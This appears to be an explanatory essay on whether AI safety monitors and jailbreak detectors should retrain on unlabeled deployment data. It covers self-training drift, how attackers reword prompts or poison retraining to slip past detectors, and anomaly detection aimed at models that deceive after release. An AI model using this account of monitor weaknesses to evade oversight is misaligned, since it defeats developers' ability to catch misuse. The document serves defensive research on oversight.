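# Should oversight methods be allowed to learn from unlabeled deployment data?

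## Judging each case alone or learning from the batch

Companies that offer AI systems to the public usually run a second system, an overseer, to judge whether the first one's inputs, outputs or actions are acceptable. The overseer may be a classifier that blocks users' requests for help with a weapon, a monitor that checks the log of what an AI agent did on someone's computer, or a probe, which is a small classifier that detects a property from the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. Developers build the overseer before release from trusted data, meaning cases that people have checked and that nobody hostile could influence. After release, the overseer processes deployment data, a far larger stream of inputs, outputs and internal records with no labels to mark which are bad. Developers can leave the overseer as they built it or let it learn from that stream too.

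If a monitor screens 100,000 interactions a day and about 10 are bad, the base rate (the share of all cases that are bad) is about one in 10,000. Real rates can be this low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) reported violation rates as low as one in 100,000 for some of Facebook's policies.

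Suppose the monitor catches nine of the ten bad interactions (a true positive rate, or TPR, of 90%) and wrongly flags one good interaction in a thousand (a false positive rate, or FPR, of 0.1%). Each day it flags 9 bad interactions and about 100 good ones, so about 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

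### Induction, transduction and adaptation

In inductive oversight, developers fix the overseer in advance and it judges each case alone, so it gives the same request the same verdict during a coordinated attack as during normal use.

Transductive oversight looks at a whole batch of unlabeled cases before judging any of them. The idea comes from Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, who set it out in a 1982 book. *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir, 2011) describes a learner that receives a labeled set together with the exact points it must label, and need not produce a rule for anything else. Vapnik thought it made little sense to solve this apparently easier problem by first solving the harder one of finding a general rule. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik,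 2013), which first appeared in 1998, calls the approach "inference from particular to particular".

The extra information in a batch is how the interactions in it resemble one another. Derbeko and colleagues analyze one method that groups all the points, labeled and unlabeled, by similarity and then uses the few known labels to label each group. Suppose the monitor waits until midnight and sorts the day's interactions this way. Eight oddly worded requests from eight accounts fall into a tight group with one known attack from the trusted data. The monitor flags all eight, though seven would have passed if judged alone.

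A learner gains nothing of this sort from a batch of one. In *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, Dughmi (2025) notes that induction and transduction are essentially equivalent for a single test case if the learner may use any predictor, but that the equivalence generally fails when several cases need labels. Gammerman and colleagues tested their method on one case at a time, telling handwritten 2s from 7s, and it made five errors in 100 where a standard classifier made one. They attributed the difference to tuning the method for confidence at the expense of accuracy. Derbeko and colleagues thought it plausible that transduction is the easier problem, but knew of no formal result showing this.

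Vapnik's guarantees also assume that the labeled cases are a random sample from the same pool as the test cases, which is rarely true for overseers. In the setting that Derbeko and colleagues adopt from him, someone draws cases at random from a fixed pool for labeling and keeps the rest as the test. The random draw connects the error on the labeled cases to the error on the others. Developers of an overseer instead label the cases they have before release, and the unlabeled cases come later from users they did not choose.

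Test-time adaptation updates a model's parameters or statistics on incoming unlabeled data, and the changed model then judges later cases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) uses the term more broadly, including methods that adapt to an entire test set at once, which it classes as transductive, and methods that adapt to each small batch separately. Only the methods it calls "online", which carry what they learned from one batch into the next, fit the narrower definition. The field is large, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) covers more than 400 papers.

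A simple online method works on normalization layers, the parts of a network that rescale each internal signal by its usual mean and spread. If $\mu_{t-1}$ is the stored mean and $\hat{\mu}_t$ is the mean in the newest batch, the update is

$$\mu_t = \rho\,\hat{\mu}_t + (1-\rho)\,\mu_{t-1}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, each batch moves the stored mean a tenth of the way toward that batch's mean, so after ten batches of changed traffic the stored mean has closed about 65% of the gap to the new one. The update uses no labels. A signal that was once far from the mean can therefore come to look ordinary within days, which is useful if users have switched language but can also make an attack look normal if they are all trying it.

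In self-training, the classifier labels new cases itself, and developers retrain it on those labels as though a person had supplied them, usually keeping only the confident ones. Liang and colleagues call such labels "inevitably inaccurate" when the data have shifted, and much of the work they survey tries to filter or correct them. If a wrong label gets through the filter, the next version of the classifier is trained to make the same mistake.

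Transduction uses a batch only to judge the cases in that batch, so a strange batch on Tuesday doesn't affect the monitor on Wednesday. Test-time adaptation and self-training change the monitor itself, so Tuesday's traffic affects how it judges everyone's requests on Wednesday, and errors can accumulate from one batch to the next. Even with transduction, though, whether the monitor flags one user's request depends partly on what other users sent that day.

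### How much the unlabeled data may decide

The most limited use of deployment data is to raise an alarm. Without changing the overseer, software compares today's traffic with last month's and alerts someone when the two differ. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can do this at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. An AI model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and authorized staff investigate the groups that look suspicious. An example run over 100,000 conversations, one day's traffic for the monitor above, cost $48.81. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on a group alone.

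Letting the data set the monitor's threshold gives the data more influence. The monitor scores each interaction as before, but it might flag the 100 highest scores each day instead of every score above a fixed cut-off. This gives reviewers a steady workload, but the number of flags doesn't rise when the number of bad cases does. On a day with 500 bad cases, at least 400 would go unflagged.

Retraining the detector changes the scores themselves. Developers might recompute its normalization statistics on last week's traffic, or redraw its boundary to run through the gaps between groups of new cases, while trusted labels still define what is bad. Trusted labels lose that role when developers also draw the labels from unlabeled data, using either the classifier's own verdicts, as in self-training, or a pattern they believe separates good from bad. A false label can do more lasting damage than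 a false alarm, which takes up an hour or so of a reviewer's time, because the label can become part of the standard developers use to measure the next version.

### What changes after release

Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to build an overseer and the data it receives in use. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the right label $y$ for each input does not, so $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. This happens when a monitor trained on English requests starts receiving half of them in Portuguese. In label shift, the base rate $p(y)$ changes, but bad cases and good cases each look as they did before. The meaning of "bad" can also change, as when a company rewrites its policy, and then $p(y \mid x)$ changes. OpenAI warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially, both because it keeps refining its definitions and because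 its users change their behavior.

No quantity of unlabeled data can reveal a pure change of meaning, since the inputs may stay exactly as they were. A change in the base rate is nearly as hard to see when bad cases are rare. Write $\theta$ for the base rate, $r$ for the TPR and $f$ for the FPR. The share of interactions that the monitor flags is

$$q = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

an identity that Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use at the image-sharing site Pinterest. In the running example the monitor flags about 109 interactions a day. If the bad cases double to 20, it flags 118. It also flags 118 if the bad cases stay at 10 and the FPR creeps from 0.100% to 0.109%, and the count alone cannot separate the two.

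This kind of creep can have a harmless cause. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, so a popular new rulebook for the game might be enough to cause it.

### Why labels are scarce

Labels would settle most of these doubts, but bad interactions are so rare that a team would need a great many labels. A team that labels 1,000 random interactions finds 0.1 bad ones on average, and nine times in ten it finds none. Finding none rules out little, because a true rate of 0.3%, or 300 bad interactions a day, would still produce an empty sample about one time in twenty. The team would have to label the whole day's traffic to expect ten bad cases.

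Large platforms face this problem. Torabi and colleagues report that Facebook could obtain roughly 1,000 new labels a day for each policy, and that for the rarest violations many days passed without a single positive label. Pooling thirty days gives 30,000 labels, but if one case in 10,000 is bad, only about three of them will be positive. A classifier trained on a trailing window may also miss emerging trends. *Prevalence*, published by Facebook's owner Meta, explains that the company gives only an upper limit on how common very infrequent violations are.

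Sampling can favor items that are more likely to be violations. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest give items a higher chance of selection if they have more views or a higher risk score from an existing classifier, then correct for the unequal probabilities to keep the estimate unbiased. An AI model labels the items at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and its labels are checked against experts' labels. Meta announced a similar use of AI in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). However, AI labeling brings back the problem of false positives. The Pinterest team calculates that at a base rate of 0.1%, even an AI labeler with an FPR of 0.1% would be wrong about roughly half of the violations it reports.

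Using a risk score to choose what to label also helps least with the bad interactions the score misses. Suppose eight of the day's ten bad interactions are among the monitor's 1,000 highest scores. Labeling 500 of those 1,000 finds four on average. Labeling 500 of the other 99,000 each day finds a bad interaction only about once every hundred days, yet developers most need to see the cases the monitor misses.

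Red teams, people who attack a system on its developer's behalf, can create bad cases for training. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may still try inputs the red team never considered, and that searching for extremely rare failures can take an impractical amount of resources.

### Asking people about a random few

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an early proposal for learning from deployment with human labels. Kumar (2016) describes the project, titled "Counterfactual Human Oversight", in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, an autonomous system flips a biased coin each time it needs a human judgment. It consults a person only on heads, which might come up 0.001% of the time, and the person may answer long after the decision. Whichever way the coin lands, the system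 predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction.

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* applies this to ordinary machine learning by labeling a random subset of the cases that arise in use and continuing to train on them. As long as the learner cannot predict which cases will be labeled, the labeled and unlabeled cases cannot noticeably differ, so good behavior on the labeled cases implies good behavior on the unlabeled ones.

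In effect, this restores the random draw that Vapnik's guarantees depend on, but it does not supply the missing bad cases. At a selection probability of 0.001%, a person would see one of the monitor's interactions a day and would wait about 27 years, on average, for a bad one. Even with 1,000 random labels a day, a monitor that missed all ten of a day's bad interactions would show no misses on the labeled sample nine days in ten.

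Christiano expected a sophisticated system to need few direct observations, because it could infer much of a person's judgment from other evidence. He thought regular consultation might be the only option for a weak system. Kumar reports another remedy, sending people the most informative decisions instead of a random selection. That should find more problems per hour of human work, but it loses the simple guarantee that random selection gives.

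His later essay *Low stakes alignment* makes the limit explicit. Training on decisions as they arise is enough when each decision matters little, because the system's behavior will change before anything irreversible happens. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a structured argument for the safety of one training method, keeps the same condition. Its bound on the share of bad outputs still holds during deployment if training continues, and that bound may be enough where a few mistakes are acceptable. This condition is met when a monitor looks for ten rude replies a day, but not when it looks for ten serious attempts to build a biological weapon.

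### Three answers

Developers can measure a fixed overseer's error rates before release, show the results to an auditor, and know that the overseer running in March is the one they tested in January. An overseer that updates daily would need daily retesting, and when only ten in 100,000 interactions are bad, nobody can collect fresh real cases fast enough. The people a fixed overseer judges also can't steer it by choosing what to send, whereas they could poison a learning one by placing chosen cases in the data it learns from. Changes in traffic are easier to detect with a fixed overseer, because a lasting rise in flags must come from the traffic. Torabi and colleagues declined to tune their model separately for each policy and day because they considered a single model that stays stable for years critical to its adoption. Their model estimates how common violations are and blocks nothing,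 but trust matters at least as much for an overseer that blocks people.

Defenders of learning reply that a test run in January measures only how well a method handles January's traffic. A fixed jailbreak detector becomes less effective as attackers change their methods. Some abuse also can't be detected from any single case. Using Clio, Anthropic's staff found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on one topic. None of the individual conversations broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated operation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes warning signs that look benign until someone reads separate conversations together. Labels for such patterns arrive late or never, but more unlabeled data is available every day.

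A supporter of fixed overseers can partly answer this by pointing out that an overseer can judge a larger unit, such as everything one account did in a month, without learning from it. OpenAI's remedy takes a similar approach. A model writes short, temporary notes on safety-relevant context, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations. Judging larger units works for patterns someone has thought to look for, but it seems much less promising for a new pattern spread across hundreds of accounts.

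A middle position lets unlabeled deployment data trigger alarms and suggest updates, but not change the overseer directly. A person investigates, collects labels where they matter most, and approves each new version before it is used. Pinterest's measurement system handles alarms in roughly this way. When a violation rate changes by more than a set amount in a week, the system pages an employee. The team then relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real.

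Somebody has then tested every version in use, and developers still get early warning of many changes. But the old overseer stays in place between the alarm and the approval, and an attacker may need only a few hours. Developers also get no warning of anything the alarm system misses. Tamkin and colleagues caution, for example, that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is no use for spotting a single example of extreme misuse.

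## A jailbreak detector retrained on its own labels

The middle position keeps a person between the deployment data and the overseer. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns without that person. It looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse. The researchers update the detector every week by self-training, which means training it on its own labels, and nobody checks whether those labels are right.

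The study covers universal jailbreaks, pieces of text that work with almost any harmful request. People can reuse and share them, and Piet and colleagues believe most jailbreaks seen so far are universal.

### Ten months of partly simulated traffic

Privacy restrictions prevent researchers from accessing the big model providers' traffic, so the team assembled a substitute dataset from public sources. It covers February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts.

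About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. They come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Archived copies of the site show how the votes for 76 jailbreaks changed over the year. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random. Half the draws imitated novices, who pick popular jailbreaks, so the chance of choosing a jailbreak rose with its total votes. The other half imitated experienced users, who follow trends, so the chance depended on how fast the votes were rising.

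The researchers collected another 900 jailbreaks from forums and prompt-sharing sites, rejecting about two-thirds of 2,674 candidates. Most jailbreaks circulate without a harmful request attached, so the researchers added a different one to each so that a detector could not succeed by memorizing requests. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations, where the researchers also found 54 jailbreaks.

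This construction makes self-training easier in at least one respect. A JailbreakChat text enters the data on the day its votes peaked and then reappears about 40 times on average, so a detector that recognizes it early has many chances to learn it.

### The weekly loop

Piet and colleagues built the first detector by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on the first month of prompts with human-checked labels. At the end of each later week, the current detector labeled every prompt that had arrived that week. The researchers added those prompts and labels to the earlier data, trained a new detector on all of it, and used that detector for the following week.

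They compared this loop with a detector left unchanged after the first month and with one retrained every week on true labels for every prompt. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, while the self-trained detector and the one with human labels each caught 99.7%. Of the roughly 3,500 jailbreaks in the nine test months, the fixed detector missed about 150 and the other two about 10 each. The fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the nine months.

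The main comparison is fairly solid. Piet and colleagues ran it with ten random seeds, and the results for both retrained detectors varied by less than a tenth of a point. The fixed detector's result varied by plus or minus two points, but the gap between it and the retrained detectors is about twice that. The team acknowledges that labeling every prompt by hand is impractical, so the detector retrained on human labels serves only as an upper bound. They did not test labeling only some of the new prompts, such as a hundred a week.

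The base rate is a bigger reason for caution. About one in six prompts in this data is a jailbreak. An average week has about 90 jailbreaks and 460 benign prompts, so a detector with an FPR of 0.1% would add a false "jailbreak" label to its training data about once every two weeks. The monitor in the earlier example, with ten bad interactions among 100,000 a day, would add about 63 true labels and 700 false ones every week, so most of the examples labeled "bad" in its successor's training data would be benign. Its developers would have to filter the labels heavily before using them, and the weekly loop's results are little evidence of how well that would work.

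### Where the gain disappeared

Piet and colleagues then varied the setup, and self-training lost much or all of its advantage in most variations. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Setup | Left alone | Self-labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
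| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| One month, retraining on the most uncertain half only | 98.0% | 97.8% | not tested |
| One month, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, classification head on a frozen model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With one week of initial labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector did half a point worse than the fixed detector. This is weak evidence of harm, because the team ran these variations only once and the fixed detector's score was unstable. At a stricter FPR of 0.3%, the order reversed, with 97.3% for self-training and 95.5% for the fixed detector. The shortfall against human labels is much clearer, at more than two points in both cases, and the self-trained detector could no longer reach an FPR of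 0.1%.

A developer should worry that the two fixed detectors, one built on a week of labels and the other on a month, had the same TPR of 98.0%, yet self-training raised one to 99.8% and lowered the other to 97.5%. The fixed detectors differed only at the stricter FPR, where the TPR was 95.5% for the week and 96.9% for the month. Measuring that difference requires labels from the later months, which self-training is supposed to make unnecessary.

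When the detector started with only one week of labels, it caught fewer jailbreaks if it was retrained less often. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, a detector retrained every two months caught 95.5% of jailbreaks, the same as one that was never retrained. The interval mattered much less when the detector started with a month of labels. Monthly and weekly retraining then both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the last month of data.

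The classification head is a small final layer trained on top of a language model whose other weights stay frozen. Training it on the detector's own labels lowered its TPR from 96.4% to 95.6%, but training it on human labels raised the TPR to 99.9%, the best result in the table. The frozen model evidently computed everything the detector needed, so the drop must have come mainly from the detector's own labels.

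Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the prompts lowered the TPR from 99.8% to 97.8%, and retraining on the most uncertain tenth lowered it to 96.8%. Uncertain prompts are the most likely to be new, but they are also the ones the detector most often mislabels. Piet and colleagues conclude that the easy prompts are needed to keep bad labels from dominating.

Wrong labels may not be the whole explanation. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at the Chinese security company Sangfor, using training examples whose labels did not come from the detector. They kept only the examples that the current detector got wrong or classified with low confidence. This lowered F1, a score that reaches 100 when a detector catches every bad case and flags no good one, by 8 to 9 points. Training on easy examples apparently preserves what a detector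 already does well.

### Drift has to be smaller than the margin

Piet and colleagues attribute their main result to slow drift. Each day they recorded the fixed detector's lowest confidence in any jailbreak, and that minimum declined so gradually that self-labels stayed virtually identical to human ones. A detector can improve by training on labels it already gets right because retraining restores the margin, the distance between the detector's boundary and the nearest cases on either side.

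Suppose a detector places every prompt on a line. Good prompts lie between 0 and 3, jailbreaks between 7 and 10, and the boundary is at 5, which leaves a margin of 2. Every week, all prompts move 1.5 to the left. After one week the jailbreaks are between 5.5 and 8.5, so the old boundary still labels every prompt correctly. Retraining on those labels moves the boundary to the middle of the new gap, at 3.5. After the second week the jailbreaks are between 4 and 7. The retrained detector catches all of them, while a detector left at 5 misses about a third.

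Now suppose the developers wait four weeks before retraining. The jailbreaks lie between 1 and 4, and the old detector labels them all good. Retraining on those labels trains the next detector to label jailbreaks good too, and collecting a million more prompts from the same week would not help.

In the notation of *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), the classifier after update $t$ is

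$$h_t = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{x \in S_t} \ell\big(f(x),\, h_{t-1}(x)\big)$$

where $S_t$ is the newest batch of unlabeled cases and $\ell$ measures disagreement. Each classifier is the best available fit to its predecessor's verdicts. The true label appears nowhere in the formula.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, worked out when a classifier can keep up with gradual change by retraining on its own labels. If some boundary separates the two classes perfectly at every step, no case moves further between updates than the margin, and unlabeled data are unlimited, the classifier never makes an error. They also tested the method on sorting school portraits taken between 1905 and 1973 by gender. A classifier trained on the oldest photographs was 98% accurate on photographs from the same years and 75% on the newest. Self-training directly on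 the newest photographs raised accuracy on them to 77%, and self-training through the intermediate years in order raised it to 84%.

A classifier that starts with some errors can pass them on and enlarge them. Write $\alpha_0$ for its starting loss, which counts a wrong verdict as 1 and a correct verdict inside the margin as a fraction. If cases move by at most $\rho$ per update and the margin is $\gamma$, Kumar and colleagues prove that the loss after $T$ updates is at most

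$$\beta^{\,T+1}\left(\alpha_0 + \text{sampling error}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{2}{1-\rho/\gamma}$$

$\beta$ is about 2.2 when the movement is a tenth of the margin, 4 when it is half, and 20 when it is nine-tenths. The proof also assumes that the share of bad cases never changes, which no overseer can count on.

Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited data, so the upper bound is not merely pessimistic. After $2T$ updates the loss is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^{T}\alpha_0$, until it reaches one half. In this worst case, a detector that starts with a loss of 0.2% and is updated weekly has a loss of at least 1.6% after eight updates, 6.4% after twelve and 25.6% after sixteen, all within four months.

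Piet and colleagues' detector went through nearly forty weekly updates without any such collapse. Its training set always includes the human-labeled first month, which probably helps, and the drift in their data was mild. Still, a developer who had only the detector's own labels would have trouble telling whether it had collapsed, because a detector trained on its predecessor's labels will mostly reproduce them, whether they are right or wrong.

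In the theory, gradual change means that each case moves a little at a time. Kumar and colleagues also tested another kind of gradual change, in which a growing share of the images came from the final period, and self-training did not help. A new family of jailbreaks that grows from 1% of traffic this week to 5% next week is gradual only in this second sense. Jailbreaks in the 2023 data rose and fell in popularity in much the same way, so self-training probably worked there because the new ones resembled jailbreaks the detector could already recognize.

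### Testing what a prompt unlocks

Piet and colleagues built a second detector, called active monitoring, for jailbreaks that resemble nothing in the training data. It needs no training and checks whether a prompt works as a jailbreak, rather than whether it looks like one.

The method starts only when a moderation tool classifies the chatbot's answer as harmful. A language model then separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request it carried, which it does correctly about 95% of the time. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with each of ten other harmful requests, all from different categories such as violence or self-harm, and submits the resulting prompts to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five categories of harm, the system flags the original prompt.

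A universal jailbreak elicits harmful answers in many categories, so counting categories rules out an important kind of false alarm. These are prompts that produce a harmful answer but don't work for other requests. If the prompt is a long piece of violent fiction, for example, the test model tends to ignore the substituted request and continue the story, so all ten answers fall into one category.

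On the 2023 data, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 81.5% of all attempts, since it ignores those that failed. The self-trained detector did better on both measures. But active monitoring did better on GCG and AutoDAN, two families of automatically generated attacks that don't appear in the data. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, it detected 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

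Going by these last figures, if 100 successful GCG prompts suddenly arrived in one week, the detector would label about 86 of them good, and the weekly loop would add them to its training set under that label. The next version could easily be worse at detecting GCG prompts.

Active monitoring has drawbacks of its own. It works only after the chatbot has answered, so it cannot stop the first use of a jailbreak. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 100,000 daily interactions in the running example. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to flag possible new threats for analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the other detector's training data. They advise against retraining on its verdicts automatically. The two detectors could help each other somewhat, since active monitoring caught 75% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and that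 the self-trained detector missed.

Active monitoring is also evidence for fixed overseers. It judges one prompt at a time and learns nothing from other users' traffic, yet its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months. It is stable because the researchers built it around what a jailbreak does, which changes much less than its wording.

### Attackers who had no detector to beat

All these results rest on Piet and colleagues' stated assumption that the attacker either does not know about the detector or does not write jailbreaks to get around it. The data hardly allowed any other assumption, because people who shared jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to overcome the chatbots' own refusals and could not react to a detector that researchers later ran over their archived posts.

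Attackers can adapt to a live detector. Someone whose prompt is blocked can reword it until it passes, which concentrates attacks near the boundary, on the side the detector labels as good. They can also switch to an approach that is new to the detector, which produces a jump larger than the margin. In both cases the successful prompts enter the next training set labeled as good, even if the attacker doesn't know that the detector retrains. An attacker who does know could also send prompts chosen to corrupt the retraining.

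There is plenty of evidence that attackers adapt. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes users prompting the model in unusual ways to trick the safety classifiers. Anthropic had already observed in January 2026 that jailbreaks were evolving to exploit previously unidentified weaknesses. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming found no universal jailbreak of the company's defense, but that the UK's AI Security Institute then developed a new attack method in February. The slow drift was observed in one year's hobbyists, and developers should not expect it from people trying to beat the detector.

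### How companies update their classifiers

The companies that have described their updates in detail use what happens after release, but people decide what counts as a mistake. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it expected new jailbreaks and would need to improve its defenses rapidly as they appeared. It later added that its cybersecurity classifiers might change in response to feedback and what it learned from their real-world behavior. It also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks.

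One such update followed the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Adjusting a classifier to catch one technique can thus make it worse for ordinary users, and a developer who tested only the reported attack would not notice.

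Another update instead made a classifier less strict. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions diverted fell by about 85%. Self-training could not have made this correction, because the old classifier would have labeled the harmless questions as harmful.

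*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber, 2026) describes a procedure close to the middle position. The guardrail uses written lists of what users may ask to check whether a customer-facing agent stays within its job. Shifts in traffic, newly observed attacks and confirmed errors can start an investigation, but they never change the active lists automatically. A stronger model judges sampled interactions without seeing the guardrail's verdict. People then review the cases where the two models disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, since both could be making the same mistake.

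Several of Uber's precautions address weaknesses of the weekly loop. The team tests each proposed change on examples that were not used to suggest it, and it keeps variants from one attack campaign together so that they can't be used both to suggest a change and to test it. It also limits how many examples may come from any one source. A new version first judges live traffic without affecting users, then handles a small share of it, and a person must approve each activation. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should block.

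Sangfor has automated much more of the work. Ming and colleagues describe a system that has been the company's main way of updating its guardrail since April 2026. When staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 related examples, labeled harmful or harmless, and automated checks test the labels. The current guardrail then classifies the examples, and the system keeps all those that the guardrail gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the rest. Piet and colleagues' loop uses the detector's verdict as the label, whereas Sangfor's system compares the verdict with a label from another source, so a wrong verdict shows where the guardrail needs more training.

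Sangfor's traffic also shows how badly self-labels could have failed. Before its update, the guardrail caught 43% of harmful prompts asking for help with gambling, a new category. Self-training would have added the other 57% to the training data labeled as harmless. The guardrail made the opposite mistake on role-play prompts, flagging 67% of the harmless ones. The updates raised the F1 score from 52 to 99 on gambling and from 84 to 98 on role-play.

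A system can also miss a threat because nothing about it looks unusual. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that updates itself on prompts it detects as unfamiliar. It adapted quickly to most waves of new jailbreaks, with a median of two update steps. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on their own set of threats, it never reacted to misinformation about territorial sovereignty or physical dangers, because the prompts read like ordinary text. Its F1 score on territorial sovereignty stayed at 19, while Sangfor's updated guardrail reached 99.

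Sangfor looks for conversations that are unfamiliar in meaning rather than form. Its software measures how far each conversation is from the training data and groups the most distant ones. Staff examine any group of at least 30 conversations and decide whether it represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques too unreliable, so staff collect these techniques from customers, internal red teams, research papers and security forums.

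In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, where the models that write the examples are also weak. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. It needed about two hours of human effort, mostly to confirm the threat and prepare examples. Ming and colleagues deliberately kept that step manual because it makes the loop "hard to poison".

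## Anomaly detection in language models with and without the test batch

The research group EleutherAI used the same models and questions to test detectors that see the whole test batch and detectors that judge each case alone, so its results show fairly directly what a batch adds. The detectors look for anomalies in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. On one model, the best detector that saw the whole batch clearly beat every detector that judged each case alone. On a second model, the lead was less than half as large.

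### The right output for an unusual reason

The detectors follow an idea that Paul Christiano described in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will still be there. If a robber is going to swap the diamond for a replica, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason, and nobody can tell the two cases apart from the picture.

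Christiano proposed starting from a trusted set of cases in which the diamond really stayed in place. Researchers would find an explanation of how the model makes its predictions on that set, then test whether the same explanation accounts for its prediction in a new case. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging the cases where the explanation fails. This differs from looking for strange inputs, since a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary one abnormally. Christiano hoped the method might also expose a model that behaved well just to get through training and began to deceive people after release.

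The plan needs an exact definition of "explanation", which the Alignment Research Center did not yet have. As a cruder substitute, experimenters treat activations that are statistical outliers relative to those on the trusted set as a sign that the model produced its output in an unusual way. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the task. A detector is given trusted inputs, on which the model's behavior is assumed to be normal, and must sort untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous. It may also be given a collection of unlabeled untrusted inputs beforehand. Jenner lists this access, and how far the normal untrusted inputs differ from the trusted ones, among the factors likely to affect the task's difficulty.

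### Alice, Bob and their substitutes

To test such detectors, researchers need a model that is known to produce answers in two different ways. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained "quirky" models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. A typical prompt asks whether Alice or Bob thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. Bob's answers are sometimes correct even though the model used the faulty rule to produce them.

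An early detector reached a mean AUROC of 0.95 on these models. AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous case gets a higher suspicion score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a detector could score this high just by detecting whether the prompt contained "Alice".

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed that shortcut by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted data are the easiest quarter of the questions, asked with four of the Alice-like names. The test data are the hardest quarter, asked with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A normal test case therefore differs from the trusted data in difficulty and name, and a good detector has to ignore both of these harmless differences.

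Johnston and colleagues call a detector "online" if it learns only from the trusted data and then judges each test case alone, which is inductive oversight. (This usage is unrelated to the online methods of test-time adaptation.) They call a detector "offline" if it also sees the unlabeled test set, which is transductive oversight. They associate inductive detection with high stakes, where a developer must catch bad behavior the first time it occurs. They consider transductive detection suited to gradual improvement, where it is acceptable to collect some bad cases first.

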